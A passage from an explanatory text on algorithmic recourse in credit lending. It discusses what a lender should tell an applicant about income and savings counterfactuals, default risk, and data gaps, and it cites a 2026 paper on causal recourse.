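The lender should tell the applicant that the current model would approve her at £47,000 if everything else stayed the same, and that about four in ten past borrowers with that profile defaulted. She needs the second fact to judge whether she wants the loan. The lender shouldn't describe the 60% repayment rate as her chance of approval, because approval is certain under the current model. It should also mention that a stricter threshold could reverse the decision, unless it is prepared to guarantee approval for a fixed period. A guarantee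 would protect her from changes to the model, but the lender would bear the risk that repayment rates fall in the meantime.

Counterfactual B, the £80,000 in savings, fails the second step, although its average probability is the same as A's. The lender shouldn't advise her to save that much. It could offer A instead, or look for a combination of income and savings that many past borrowers had. If she asks about savings, the lender should tell her that it has too few comparable borrowers to know whether more savings would help.

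The advice would be different for someone who already has £80,000. She would lose little by applying again, and a loan officer could review her case alongside the five predictions. The lender could also collect data cheaply by making a few small loans to such people, since one outcome would nearly settle which models are right about B. It should treat these loans as a trial, because there is a 40% chance that almost none of the borrowers would repay.

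If she can't make either change, the lender can still tell her that her income counted most against her and that £40,000 would not be enough. Her own record is ordinary, so there is data to support these explanations, though not B.

Any advice about the future also assumes that the rest of the applicant's life stays much the same. By the time she earns £47,000, her health or job security may be different, and the lender should tell her that its estimate doesn't allow for this. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) treats recourse as repeated decisions about one person, whose unrecorded circumstances may partly change between decisions. It also develops methods for learning the effects of recourse from records of the same people before and after they make a change. If the lender keeps such records, it can eventually find out whether people who raise their income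 to £47,000 repay as often as people who earned that much all along.
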